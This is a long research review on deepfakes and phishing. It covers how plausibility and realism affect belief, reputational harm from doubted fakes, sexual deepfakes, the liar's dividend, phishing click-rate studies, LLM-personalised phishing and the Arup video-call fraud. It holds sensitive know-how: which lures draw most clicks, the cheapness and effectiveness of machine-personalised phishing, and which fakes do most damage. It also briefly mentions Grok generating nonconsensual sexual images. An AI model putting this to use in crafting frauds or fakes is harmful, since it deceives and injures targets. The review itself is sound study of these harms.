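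This result counts against the claim that realism makes no difference, because more people accepted the same words when the voice was more convincing. Someone who thinks realism stops mattering above a certain threshold could reply that the versions with actors were still below it, since most people recognised them as fakes. A decisive test would have to take a fake that most viewers already accept and make it more realistic.

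In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove doubts about content by filming an unknown presenter explaining how viruses work, a subject on which few viewers would have strong opinions or much knowledge. Viewers rated the video's credibility from 1 to 7. In one experiment, the researchers laid a faint, badly timed copy of the picture over the original, and the average rating among 333 people fell from 6.2 to 5.8. The distortion made the video unpleasant to watch, but deepfakes don't have this kind of flaw.

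In another experiment, 365 people watched either an original video or a version in which the presenter's face, voice or both had been replaced with synthetic ones made with 2023 tools. Replacing both lowered credibility from 6.18 to 5.64, about half a standard deviation. Replacing only one had no significant effect. Of the people who saw the fully synthetic version, 54% said that someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% for the original. Yet that group still rated the video as quite credible and learned as much as everyone else.

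Viewers found the fully synthetic version of the video about as easy to process as the original. Wegmann and colleagues had expected flaws to make the video harder to process and therefore less credible, just as hard-to-read print makes a sentence seem less true. Flaws may instead lower credibility by raising suspicion, since viewers who thought someone had altered the video tended to find it less credible. But the study measured ease with a single slider, which most people pushed to one end or the other, so it might have missed a small difference.

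A more sophisticated technique does not always make a more realistic fake. Weikmann and colleagues had 802 Austrians rate the credibility of their von der Leyen posts on a seven-point scale. The deepfake scored about 0.6 points below both the cheapfake and the decontextualised video, and about 1.1 points below the genuine one. It probably did worst because the imitator's voice and the altered lips were less lifelike than the real recordings in the other versions. This is evidence that realism affects credibility, even though the cruder fakes scored higher.

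Misperceptions followed a different order. Weikmann and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed that von der Leyen favoured giving preference to Christian refugees. Average agreement was 3.47 out of 7 after the genuine video, 3.87 after the decontextualised one, 4.01 after the deepfake and 4.25 after the cheapfake. Only the deepfake and the cheapfake differed reliably from the genuine video, and they did not differ reliably from each other. In both, von der Leyen appeared to say the false claim aloud, whereas in the decontextualised version it appeared only in the caption.

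That finding comes from one of four questions. The other three, about wider beliefs such as whether Christian refugees enjoy special benefits under EU rules, showed no reliable differences. The question about von der Leyen also resembled an earlier one about what the post had said, so some people may have reported what they had heard rather than what they now believed. People who opposed immigration did not find the fakes more credible, although motivated reasoning might predict that they would. However, the study measured attitudes to immigration in general, and the videos were about Christian refugees from Ukraine.

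The strongest signs that quality matters come from an experiment with amateur fakes. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025), a first-year undergraduate with no special training made political deepfakes using tools available online. The researchers presented 443 people with invented scandals about two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of people who read about a scandal as text later said they remembered it happening. The figure was 14% for homemade audio and video fakes, and 25% for a better fake that the student made with a paid service.

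The voting results in the same experiment were much less orderly. Hedrih reports that the paid-service fake made people 23% less willing to vote for Harris, while audio alone made them 31% less willing. Murphy and colleagues report in their abstract that the largest fall was up to 20%. None of the fakes reduced willingness to vote for McDonald. Murphy and colleagues conclude that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text, a more cautious conclusion than the memory figures alone would suggest.

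When the researchers asked people directly at the end, 76% to 78% correctly picked out the false story, but a third also called a true one false. So people didn't always keep a false memory from the middle of the experiment when given a reason to reconsider it. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effects, although by then the researchers had told participants which stories were false.

*What Looks Good and Familiar Seems Real* reports a study conducted in 2024, in which 298 people in China each watched 11 short videos of people sharing advice on subjects such as health and technology. Four videos were genuine, four had the words and voices of genuine videos but different faces, and three were face-swapped videos that spread false information. Viewers used seven-point scales to rate each video's technical quality, how familiar they were with its content, how real it seemed and how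 much they trusted the speaker.

For the videos with false information, each extra point of perceived quality was associated with 0.62 more points of perceived realness, compared with only 0.16 for a point of familiarity. The figures for trust in the speaker were almost the same. Higher perceived quality also made people worse at identifying the synthetic videos. Taken at face value, this is the clearest result in favour of realism.

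There are good reasons not to take this result at face value. The researchers did not control how good or how familiar the videos seemed to each viewer. People who believed a video may have rated its quality more highly for that reason, and "good quality" and "real" are close to being the same judgment. Familiarity also differs from plausibility, because someone can know a health myth well and know that it's false. When the researchers did change realism, by swapping the face in a genuine video, perceived realness fell by only about 0.1 points, perhaps because the face swaps were very good, and trust in the speaker did not reliably change.

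### Why the results disagree

Odds give a rough way to compare results that researchers reported as percentages. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds that a person would accept, believe or remember the fake.

| What changed | Outcome | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelosi's words, from implausible to plausible | Accepted as authentic | 38.5% | 69.6% | 3.7 |
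| Warren scandal, from text to video | Deceived | 42% | 42% | 1.0 |
| Presidents' voices, from an actor to text-to-speech | Fake not detected | 17% | 28% | 1.9 |
| Irish scandals, from text to a homemade fake | Remembered as real | 6% | 14% | 2.6 |
| Irish scandals, from a homemade to a paid-service fake | Remembered as real | 14% | 25% | 2.0 |

The largest figure in any single row is 3.7, for the change in the plausibility of Pelosi's words, but moving from text to the paid-service fake in the Irish experiment multiplied the odds by about 5.2. The Pelosi figure also comes from reversing a politician's views, whereas the presidents' voices only went from fairly good to better. A smaller change in plausibility, such as having Pelosi endorse a slightly unusual policy, might have multiplied the odds by much less.

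Experiments that report average ratings show a similar pattern. Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π converts it to an approximate number of standard deviations, assuming that people's underlying opinions follow a roughly bell-shaped curve. The Pelosi result then comes to about 0.7 standard deviations. The fully synthetic presenter in the virus video lost 0.5, and the von der Leyen deepfake was 0.3 less credible than the cheapfake. Plausibility still has the larger effect, but the gap is small enough that a larger difference in realism could reverse the order.

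Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers asked. Asking people directly whether a video is fake makes them look for flaws, so realism seems more important than it would be to someone watching casually. Groh and colleagues asked this question, and in their first experiment they also told people that half of the speeches were fake. Hameleers and colleagues let viewers decide what to mention, and many mentioned what the speaker said.

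Credibility ratings can also mislead because they may combine belief in a video's content with judgments of its authenticity. Wegmann and colleagues averaged ratings of how accurate, authentic and believable the video was. A viewer who noticed an artificial face but accepted every fact about viruses would lower only the authenticity rating, and the average would fall even though the viewer's belief in the content hadn't changed. Weikmann and colleagues similarly averaged ratings of factual correctness and authenticity. A realistic fake can therefore score better on "credibility" without being any better at persuading people that its claim is true.

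A fake may change memory or attitudes without being believed. A person may remember an event because a video made it easy to picture, without having judged the video credible. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that viewers may think worse of a politician after a fake they don't believe. The clips in that research contained extreme shifts in political rhetoric, which made the deception easier to spot.

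The quality of the fakes also matters, and it varies widely. Ching and colleagues found that researchers had used everything from phone apps to videos by professional artists. When a poor deepfake does no better than text, the result shows little about a good one. Weikmann and colleagues cite research, including *Assessing the perceived credibility of deepfakes* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which people found high-quality deepfakes as credible as authentic videos. The review states that no study had examined technical factors, but Jin and colleagues did vary the video's sharpness, length and editing. In the other part of their research, which Ching and colleagues describe, a higher number of views made a deepfake seem more credible, so cues from the platform can matter as well.

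The plausibility of the script limits how much difference better footage can make. The virus video averaged more than 6 out of 7 before Wegmann and colleagues changed anything, so they could show that flaws reduce credibility, but not that better quality makes a doubtful claim more believable. Realism can make more difference in scandals about little-known or invented politicians, and in many of the claims used in ordinary frauds.

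### An experiment that would vary both

None of these studies randomly assigned people to fakes that varied independently in plausibility and realism. Ching and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Hameleers and others that partly did this. People found a deepfake more credible when it agreed with their politics, and agreement made the same message in text more credible to the same extent. This suggests that agreement and medium affect credibility separately. But the researchers couldn't assign people's politics at random, and agreeing with a message isn't the same as expecting a politician to say it.

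A full test would begin with several claims about several people. A separate group who never see the fakes would estimate how likely each claim is. The researchers would choose claims that this group considered unlikely, uncertain and likely, and produce several versions of each, from a plain caption to a rough fake to a nearly perfect one. People who don't understand the language could rate how realistic the videos look, so that the words don't affect their ratings. Other people would each see one randomly chosen version of one claim, mixed in with genuine clips.

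Afterwards, viewers would estimate how likely the claim is to be true and, separately, how likely the recording is to be genuine. The first answer measures the change in belief, and the second shows whether an implausible claim makes the same footage seem less genuine. Asking some viewers again a few weeks later would show whether the better fakes affect belief for longer.

The results would depend on the scale. In the earlier example, a crude fake has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a polished one has a ratio of 20.

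| Belief beforehand | After the crude fake | After the polished fake | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 69% | 51 points |
| 50% | 67% | 95% | 29 points |

In both rows, polish multiplies the odds by 10, although the percentages make it seem to help the less plausible claim much more. A researcher who compared percentages would report that plausibility and realism interact, when in this example they act independently. The analysis should therefore use the logarithm of the odds, because factors that multiply the odds add up on that scale.

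Each theory predicts a different pattern. If viewers follow Bayes' rule and judge the words and the recording separately, greater realism will add the same amount to belief at every level of plausibility. If odd words make people look for flaws, realism will add more to belief in implausible claims, because a nearly perfect fake has few flaws to find. If people dismiss implausible claims without looking closely, realism will add less to belief in those claims. If the threshold claim is right, improving a fake that already passes as a real recording will add nothing.

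Telling these patterns apart takes many participants. In the simplest design, with two levels of each factor and equal groups, the uncertainty about an interaction is twice the uncertainty about the effect of realism alone. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many people. About 350 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a realism effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but an interaction of the same size would need about 1,400, and one half that size would need about 5,600. These figures assume one fake per person, and researchers would need more people if different claims produced very different results.

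Hameleers and colleagues kept their videos of Pelosi private to prevent their spread, so other researchers can't test the same videos with new words or better lip movements. Wegmann and colleagues could publish theirs because the presenter was unknown and the content harmless. An invented politician would be almost as safe, but viewers wouldn't know what that politician was likely to say, so researchers would have to make the claim itself implausible rather than out of character.

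## When does a fake do damage although people doubt it?

Experimenters usually ask whether people accept a fake as genuine, but a politician who loses support over a fake is worse off whether or not the audience believed it. Weikmann and colleagues found that people could form a false belief from a video they rated as not credible. People's opinions of a person may depend even less on whether they believe the fake.

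### Videos that few people find believable

In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Hameleers, Van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber followed viewers of such videos for a week. Their main result is in the title. According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), they recruited over 3,000 adults in the US and the Netherlands in 2021. The researchers surveyed participants at the start, two days later, and three days after that.

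Some participants watched a genuine political speech and others watched a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Pelosi sympathised with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol and suggested that Americans needed to fight to win their country back. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigration.

Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. The politicians' own supporters changed their opinions most, while the opinions of people who already disliked them could not fall much further. American viewers did not become more sympathetic to the riot. Seeing the video twice lowered their opinion of Pelosi further without making the video any more believable.

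The researchers also tested two defences. Tips on spotting false news, which some people read before the video, had almost no effect. A fact-check straight after the video made people believe it even less, but did not repair the politician's reputation.

The average rating may have fallen because of a minority who believed the video. If a quarter of viewers believed it and each lowered their rating of Pelosi by two points, the average would fall by half a point even if nobody else changed their mind. The fact-check result makes this explanation less likely, because if it were right, reducing belief should have undone some of the damage. But the people who kept believing the video after the fact-check may have been the ones whose opinion of Pelosi had fallen.

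Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. Damage that lasts a few days usually matters little, but it could matter a good deal just before an election. The participants also saw the video only once or twice, while a real campaign could keep showing it.

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber showed 1,187 people in the same two countries deepfakes of a prominent Democratic politician. People found the deepfake with plausible content substantially more credible than those with implausible content, but the implausible ones damaged the politician's standing more.

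This doesn't prove that a fake that nobody believes can do harm. Out-of-character words are often also more damaging, since politicians try not to say things that would ruin them. A few viewers who believe something terrible can lower the average opinion of a politician more than many viewers who believe something mild.

Suppose a mild accusation has a prior of 1/3 and lowers each believer's support for a politician by one point, while a grave accusation has a prior of 5% and lowers it by five points. The expected damage is the rise in belief multiplied by the drop in support. The table uses the same likelihood ratios as before, 2 for a crude fake and 20 for a polished one.

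| Accusation | Damage from a crude fake | Damage from a polished fake |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Grave | 0.23 | 2.31 |

Viewers are always more confident that the mild accusation is true, but the grave one does more damage. Making the fake more realistic multiplies the damage from the grave accusation by about ten and the damage from the mild one by 3.5. With these invented numbers, a forger does the most harm with a realistic fake of a grave, unlikely accusation, even if most viewers would dismiss a crude version.

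### Judging guilt from a video labelled as fake

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) told some viewers that a video was fake. In their first two experiments, Americans watched what looked like hidden-camera footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. An actor played Carter in the genuine version, and the researchers swapped in another actor's face to make the deepfake. In a control version, slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

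Before watching the video, some people read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning that deepfake videos exist. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table shows the average ratings in the second experiment (275 participants).

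| Warning | Deepfake | Genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The average in the control group was −0.29. The deepfake therefore raised guilt ratings by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific one, so more than a third of its influence remained. The averages in the first experiment, with 175 people, were similar, at 0.87 with the specific warning and −0.40 in the control group. In the third experiment, 223 people in the UK judged whether a vegan influencer had eaten a burger. Ratings averaged 1.04 when they had read that the video was a deepfake, but this experiment had no control version.

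Some participants didn't believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky also looked at those who said the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, these 52 people gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as in the whole group that read the warning. Slightly more than half of them thought Carter was guilty and cited what he said in the video.

That may be less irrational than it sounds. The researchers seem to have included people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked if the video was a deepfake. Take a viewer who is 70% sure that it is fake, and who would otherwise think Carter as likely to be guilty as innocent. If a fake confession proves nothing and a genuine one proves guilt, the probability that Carter is guilty is:

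0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65

"Maybe yes" is then a reasonable answer to the question of guilt. A viewer who is certain the video is fake should stay at 50%, so a stricter test would include only such viewers.

Clark and Lewandowsky raise a different problem, which is that some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story. They were judging a fictional man, Carter, from a fake video within a fictional story, and people readily call a film character guilty while knowing that the film is fiction. The researchers saw no sign of this in the participants' written explanations but say they can't rule it out. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, whereas voters usually know something about a real politician.

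Without a warning, the quality of the video made almost no difference to guilt ratings, but it may affect whether people accept a warning. After the specific warning, people were more confident that the deepfake was fake (1.88 on the same scale) than that the genuine video was fake (0.97). Of those who thought the deepfake was fake, 71% pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, while only 43% mentioned the warning. A more realistic deepfake would give viewers fewer reasons of their own to accept that it is fake.

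### Why a discredited video might still influence people

People often keep using information after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research on jurors who hear evidence and are then told by the judge to disregard it. One explanation is that people build an account of what happened, and a correction that only removes part of it leaves a gap. A viewer who sets aside Carter's confession has no other story about Carter to replace it. If this is right, a correction should work better when it also explains who made the fake and why.

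A fake may also do damage through association. Seeing Pelosi's face while hearing a call to fight may link the two in memory, much as an advertisement links a car with mountain scenery, without persuading anyone that she said it. This would explain why a second viewing further damaged her reputation but did not make the video more believable, and why people's opinions of her changed while their opinions of the riot did not.

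A fake may also shock or anger people before they decide it is false, and the feeling may outlast that decision. Emotion could explain why supporters reacted most strongly, why fact-checks didn't help and why the damage faded within days.

Association and emotion don't explain the judgments about Carter very well, because guilt is a question of fact and many participants explicitly relied on what he said. More than one mechanism is probably at work. Researchers could learn more by comparing a basic fact-check with one that also explains where the fake came from. The explanation should help if the problem is a gap in the story, but do little if the problem is a lingering feeling.

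### Sexual deepfakes

Some of the damage to politicians may come from viewers who half believe a fake. Sexual deepfakes are clearer evidence that a fake can do harm even when people don't believe it. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, describes how people circulated a fabricated pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in 2018, in retaliation for her outspoken activism. According to Mahr, few believed that the video was real, but it led to a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats.

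Mahr builds on philosophers who argue that the central wrong of these fakes is making and circulating sexual images of someone without consent. The person depicted loses control over how others see her, and she learns from the fake that someone else has taken that control. Mahr also cites research in which survivors of image-based abuse, including deepfakes, reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

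People who make sexual deepfakes often have aims that don't require anyone to believe the fakes are real. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) used interviews with 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia to study their experiences, according to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* reports that women were often the targets when perpetrators wanted to harm, control or sexualise someone. Perpetrators who targeted men did so for money, for laughs or to humiliate them. Many perpetrators blamed the victim or called the abuse a joke. None had faced legal consequences, and victims had little or no recourse even when police knew about the abuse.

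Twenty-five interviews can show what kinds of motives and harms exist, but not how common they are. A fake may also do damage without fooling its audience. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey in which 18% of people had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, most often out of curiosity.

Belief matters for some of the harm. A blackmailer's threat is stronger if the victim expects an employer or relative to think the image is genuine. But a victim may pay even if those people would know it was fake, because the thought of them seeing it is unbearable.

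Realism probably adds to the harm even when people doubt a fake, because others must be able to recognise the victim and a lifelike nude image looks more like real exposure than a clumsy collage does. It is hard to establish how much each improvement in realism adds, because making sexual fakes of real people at several levels of quality to test this would itself be abuse.

Once the likeness is recognisable, the ease of making such images may matter more than further realism. Mahr describes how, in early 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, generate sexualised images of women without their consent, and how hundreds of these images spread within days. Flynn et al. call for countries to cooperate in regulating the availability and advertising of deepfake tools, as well as making the abuse a crime.

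Plausibility, by contrast, has little to do with this harm. The video could humiliate Ayyub without anyone thinking it likely that she had appeared in pornography. Mahr cites a 2023 count by the technology blog Security Hero, which found that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. If that count is right, a comparison of plausibility and realism that considers only deception also leaves out the most common use of deepfakes. The figure measures the share of videos rather than of harm, but it suggests that research on political deception covers only a small part of what people do with the technology.

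### The liar's dividend

The existence of deepfakes can do damage even when the video in question is real. A politician caught on video can falsely call it a deepfake, and Chesney and Citron named the benefit of this lie the "liar's dividend". The lie depends on deepfakes' reputation for realism, because people will believe it only if they think a forger could have made such a convincing video.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes a video that showed Gabon's president in good health. An allegation that it was a deepfake helped to spur an attempted military coup. Politicians were calling genuine recordings fake before many people had heard of deepfakes. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were genuine.

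Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to measure the dividend. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals over insensitive or embarrassing remarks by former politicians of both parties. In four of the experiments, the politician then either did not respond or falsely called the story misinformation. The politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days in one version of the false claim, and blamed political opponents in another.

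When people had only read about the scandal, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who falsely claimed the story was misinformation. Even people from the opposing party became more supportive.

Video evidence was much harder to dismiss in these experiments because people trusted it. Schiff and colleagues tested each version of the claim against video twice. Only one of the four tests showed a benefit, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. The appeal to uncertainty failed both times, even though the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first video experiment to 8% in the second.

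Deepfakes may also have little to do with the benefit for text scandals. Schiff and colleagues found that the appeal to uncertainty gained the politician only 0.06 standard deviations more support than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Plain denials might work better now that people know about fake news, but the experiment couldn't test that.

The lie didn't always work by changing what people believed, either. In the last experiment, 44% of people believed the politician had made the offensive remark when the politician stayed silent, compared with about 35% after a false claim of misinformation. But three earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no reliable effect on belief, although support for the politician usually rose. People can apparently forgive a politician for a scandal they still believe happened, just as they can think worse of one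 because of a video they doubt.

In a study of 182 people in Germany in early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues found that falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake greatly helped the politician shown in it. Participants watched real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Some then read an apology, and others read a statement that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings of leadership ability averaged about 3 after the apology and 4.1 to 4.4 after the false deepfake statement.

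This comparison makes the lie look especially effective, because an apology confirms that the politician did something wrong. No group saw the politician stay silent. The lie made people more likely to think the footage was manipulated, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about a sixth of the lie's advantage over the apology. Much of the rest may reflect how badly people rate someone who admits to being drunk at work.

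Still, participants who saw one of the politicians take responsibility and apologise were, on average, unsure whether the genuine video was real. They gave it a mean rating of 4.09 on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), where 4 meant "undecided".

### Rejecting genuine footage

People can also doubt genuine footage without a politician encouraging them to. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 18 genuine and 18 AI-made clips, all without sound, to 87 people. Participants called the genuine clips AI-generated 36% of the time, and about half the time when the clips showed natural scenery.

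Sarfraz and colleagues' figures show how little a realistic appearance now proves. Participants judged 64% of the genuine clips to be real, and 57% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a text description. A viewer's impression that a clip looked real therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 for telling genuine footage from these fakes. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards assuming that videos are synthetic, but their averages don't support this. Across all 36 clips, half of which were AI-generated, participants answered "AI-generated" only about 46% of the time.

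Watching AI videos may make people more suspicious of what they see next. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, an experiment with 100 people, one group first watched videos clearly labelled as AI-generated, while the other watched videos made by humans. Both then watched human-made videos. The group that had seen AI videos reported more doubt about the authenticity of the later ones and less confidence in their own judgments. These are self-reports made soon afterwards, so they don't show how long the doubt lasts.

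Warnings do similar harm. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, merely mentioning that deepfakes exist cut the average guilt rating after the genuine confession from 2.18 to 1.49, but did not reliably make people more likely to call the video a deepfake. The researchers recommend against such generic warnings. Wrongly labelling the genuine video as a deepfake reduced the rating to 1.29, though most viewers still thought Carter guilty. Someone who can get a false label attached to real evidence may therefore weaken it.

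Under Bayes' rule, doubt of this kind makes plausibility more important. In the earlier example, cheap forgery tools cut the likelihood ratio of a clean recording from 20 to 2. That makes little difference for an event people already considered very likely, but for one they considered only 5% likely, a genuine recording would raise their belief to 10% instead of 51%. More realistic fakes would do most of their damage by weakening belief in genuine recordings of unexpected events.

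## What decided the damage in real frauds and election campaigns?

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely find out what people believed, but they can sometimes count their actions. The largest counts come from phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to get someone to click a link, open a file or give away information. Many employers send harmless test versions to their own staff, so they have records of which messages people act on.

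### Scoring a false email

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Phish Scale to rate how hard a phishing email is to recognise. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to combine two scores, one for cues in the email and one for "premise alignment", which is how well the email's story fits the recipients' work.

Raters count every instance of 23 kinds of cue, such as spelling mistakes, an imitation logo or a link that hides its true address. Up to eight cues counts as few, 9 to 14 as some, and 15 or more as many. More cues give readers more chances to notice that something is wrong, so the count roughly measures how unrealistic the email is.

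For premise alignment, raters give five elements a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. E1 is how closely the email mimics a workplace process, E2 its relevance to the recipients' jobs, E3 its fit with current events, and E4 how much it makes people worry about not clicking. E5 is how far training or warnings have prepared people for this kind of email. The rating is:

alignment = E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 − E5

A rating of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. In a finance department, an email about a late payment might score 6, 8, 2 and 6, minus 4 for training, for a total of 18. The same email might score only 4 among laboratory scientists. The table shows how hard an email is to recognise as a fake for each combination of the two scores.

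| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Moderate | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some | Moderate to least difficult | Moderate | Very difficult |
| Many | Least difficult | Moderate | Moderate |

The scale comes close to separating plausibility from realism, but some of its items blur the two. Raters count posing as a colleague and mimicking a business process as cues that an email is fake, although both can make it more convincing. A fake invoice that resembles the usual ones therefore scores as easier to recognise on one measure and harder on the other. Worry about not clicking is separate from both plausibility and realism, because people may click on an email they think is probably fake if ignoring a real one would have serious consequences for them.

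Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, used the scale at an American financial technology company, where 12,511 employees each received one simulated phishing email. They clicked on 7.0% of the emails that raters considered easy to recognise, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

Those figures don't show whether plausibility or realism made the difference, partly because the ratings don't follow the official scale. The raters called an email about security vulnerabilities hard, although its 18 cues and low alignment should have put it in the easiest category. They called an email about American Express charges easy and one about a performance review hard, although both had 16 cues and high alignment. Every email also had at least 13 cues, so the experiment didn't test nearly flawless fakes.

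### Ten lures at one hospital system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a larger test of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health. In each of eight months in 2023, every employee received one of ten simulated phishing emails. The health system randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training, which they saw only if they clicked, or to a control group that saw an error page. It also randomly varied the order in which people received the emails.

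| Subject of the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.8% |
| Stolen password | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared document | 9.0% |
| Shared medical document | 9.2% |
| Document to sign | 9.6% |
| New building evacuation plan | 10.3% |
| Speeding ticket | 18.6% |
| New dress code | 27.7% |
| New vacation and sick leave policy | 30.8% |

The odds of clicking were about 24 times as high for the vacation email as for the Outlook one. In the Pelosi experiment, making the words plausible multiplied the odds of acceptance by only 3.7. Training made little difference to clicking by comparison, as the average click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group.

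All ten emails came from the same vendor's template library, so they were probably of similar technical quality, which suggests that the story mattered a great deal. But Ho and colleagues did not rate the emails on the Phish Scale, and plausibility doesn't explain the whole ranking. The benefits and vacation emails were both written as routine messages from human resources, yet four times as many people clicked on the vacation email. The speeding ticket email had nothing to do with hospital work, but it drew twice as many clicks as the shared document email, perhaps because it included a warning that the fine would increase.

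Password warnings are also ordinary at work, but hardly anyone clicked on them, perhaps because employees had learned that fraudsters favour this story. By Bayes' rule, a message is weak evidence that its sender is genuine if a real IT department and a fraudster are both likely to send it, however well it fits the workplace.

Stakes seem to matter among students too. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing tests, describes an experiment in which 7,225 undergraduates each received one of several imitation emails. A threat about course registration drew clicks from 37.3% of recipients, compared with 13.3% across all versions. Click rates therefore measure fear and curiosity as well as belief, since a student who thought the threat had only a one-in-five chance of being real might still have clicked to avoid losing a place on a course.

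Even poor fakes can succeed if an attacker keeps sending them, because the attacker may need to get into only one account. At UC San Diego Health, about 10% of employees clicked a phishing link in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least one by the end of the eighth month.

### Does personalisation or better writing help more?

Language models could help fraudsters by writing more fluently or by fitting each message to its recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) compared these advantages in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a test on 7,741 employees of a German university. Employees received either a generic or a personalised email, written by either a person or a language model.

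| Email | Written by a person | Written by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4.1% clicked | 3.7% clicked |
| Personalised | 24.2% clicked | 10.0% clicked |

The researchers' software personalised each email by searching the web for the recipient's address and having language models summarise the results, choose a suitable fictitious sender and write the message. The emails were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations. For the human-written ones, a senior phishing researcher spent five minutes reading about each recipient and two minutes writing.

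Machine-written prose gave no advantage by itself, while personalisation clearly raised the click rate. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit of personalisation, because the researchers could personalise emails only for people with information online, and most of the generic emails went to people without any. Among people with information online, roughly 6% to 8% clicked in the machine-written generic email, depending on how much information there was. Between 6% and 13% clicked in the personalised ones, with the lowest rate among people who had the most information. The generic emails also had different subjects from the personalised ones, a password reset and a staff survey, so personalisation was not the only difference.

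*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment with 101 people, also found that personalised emails worked much better. The click rate was 12% for control emails and 54% for personalised emails, whether human experts or an automated AI system had produced them. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a 20-point difference between the experts and the AI. Its result therefore does not contradict the human advantage that Czybik and colleagues found.

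The lower click rate of machine-written emails may not matter to an attacker. In the German test, the expert needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, which drew 24 clicks. The language models wrote more than 3,000 for about three cents each, and these drew 330 clicks. The models' emails were fairly plausible, though less so than the expert's, and they did more damage because they reached more people.

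### The video call at Arup

A fraud against the engineering and design firm Arup in January 2024 is a better test than emails of how far a realistic recording can overcome suspicion. According to the South China Morning Post, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, saying the company had to make a secret transaction. The employee then joined a video conference with people who seemed to be the chief financial officer and other staff, and made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$26 million) to five bank accounts over a week.

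Police officer Baron Chan told reporters that everyone else on the call was an impersonation. He said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

This is a case of realism overcoming implausibility only if the employee was suspicious before the call. Dezeen, crediting CNN, reports that according to police he was suspicious at first but felt reassured by people who "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized". Fortune (2024) also credits CNN when it reports that he put his suspicion aside, so the two reports are not independent. Tech Monitor quotes Chan saying that the employee paid because the people on the call looked real, which supports the claim that the call convinced him but not the claim that he had doubts beforehand.

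The account is credible, but it comes through the police, and an employee who has just lost HK$200 million of his employer's money has reason to stress how convincing the fakes were. If the account is right, the call was strong evidence to him. If he thought there was a 10% chance that the request was genuine and needed to be 90% sure before paying, the call would have had to multiply the odds that it was genuine by 81, four times as much as the polished fake in the earlier examples.

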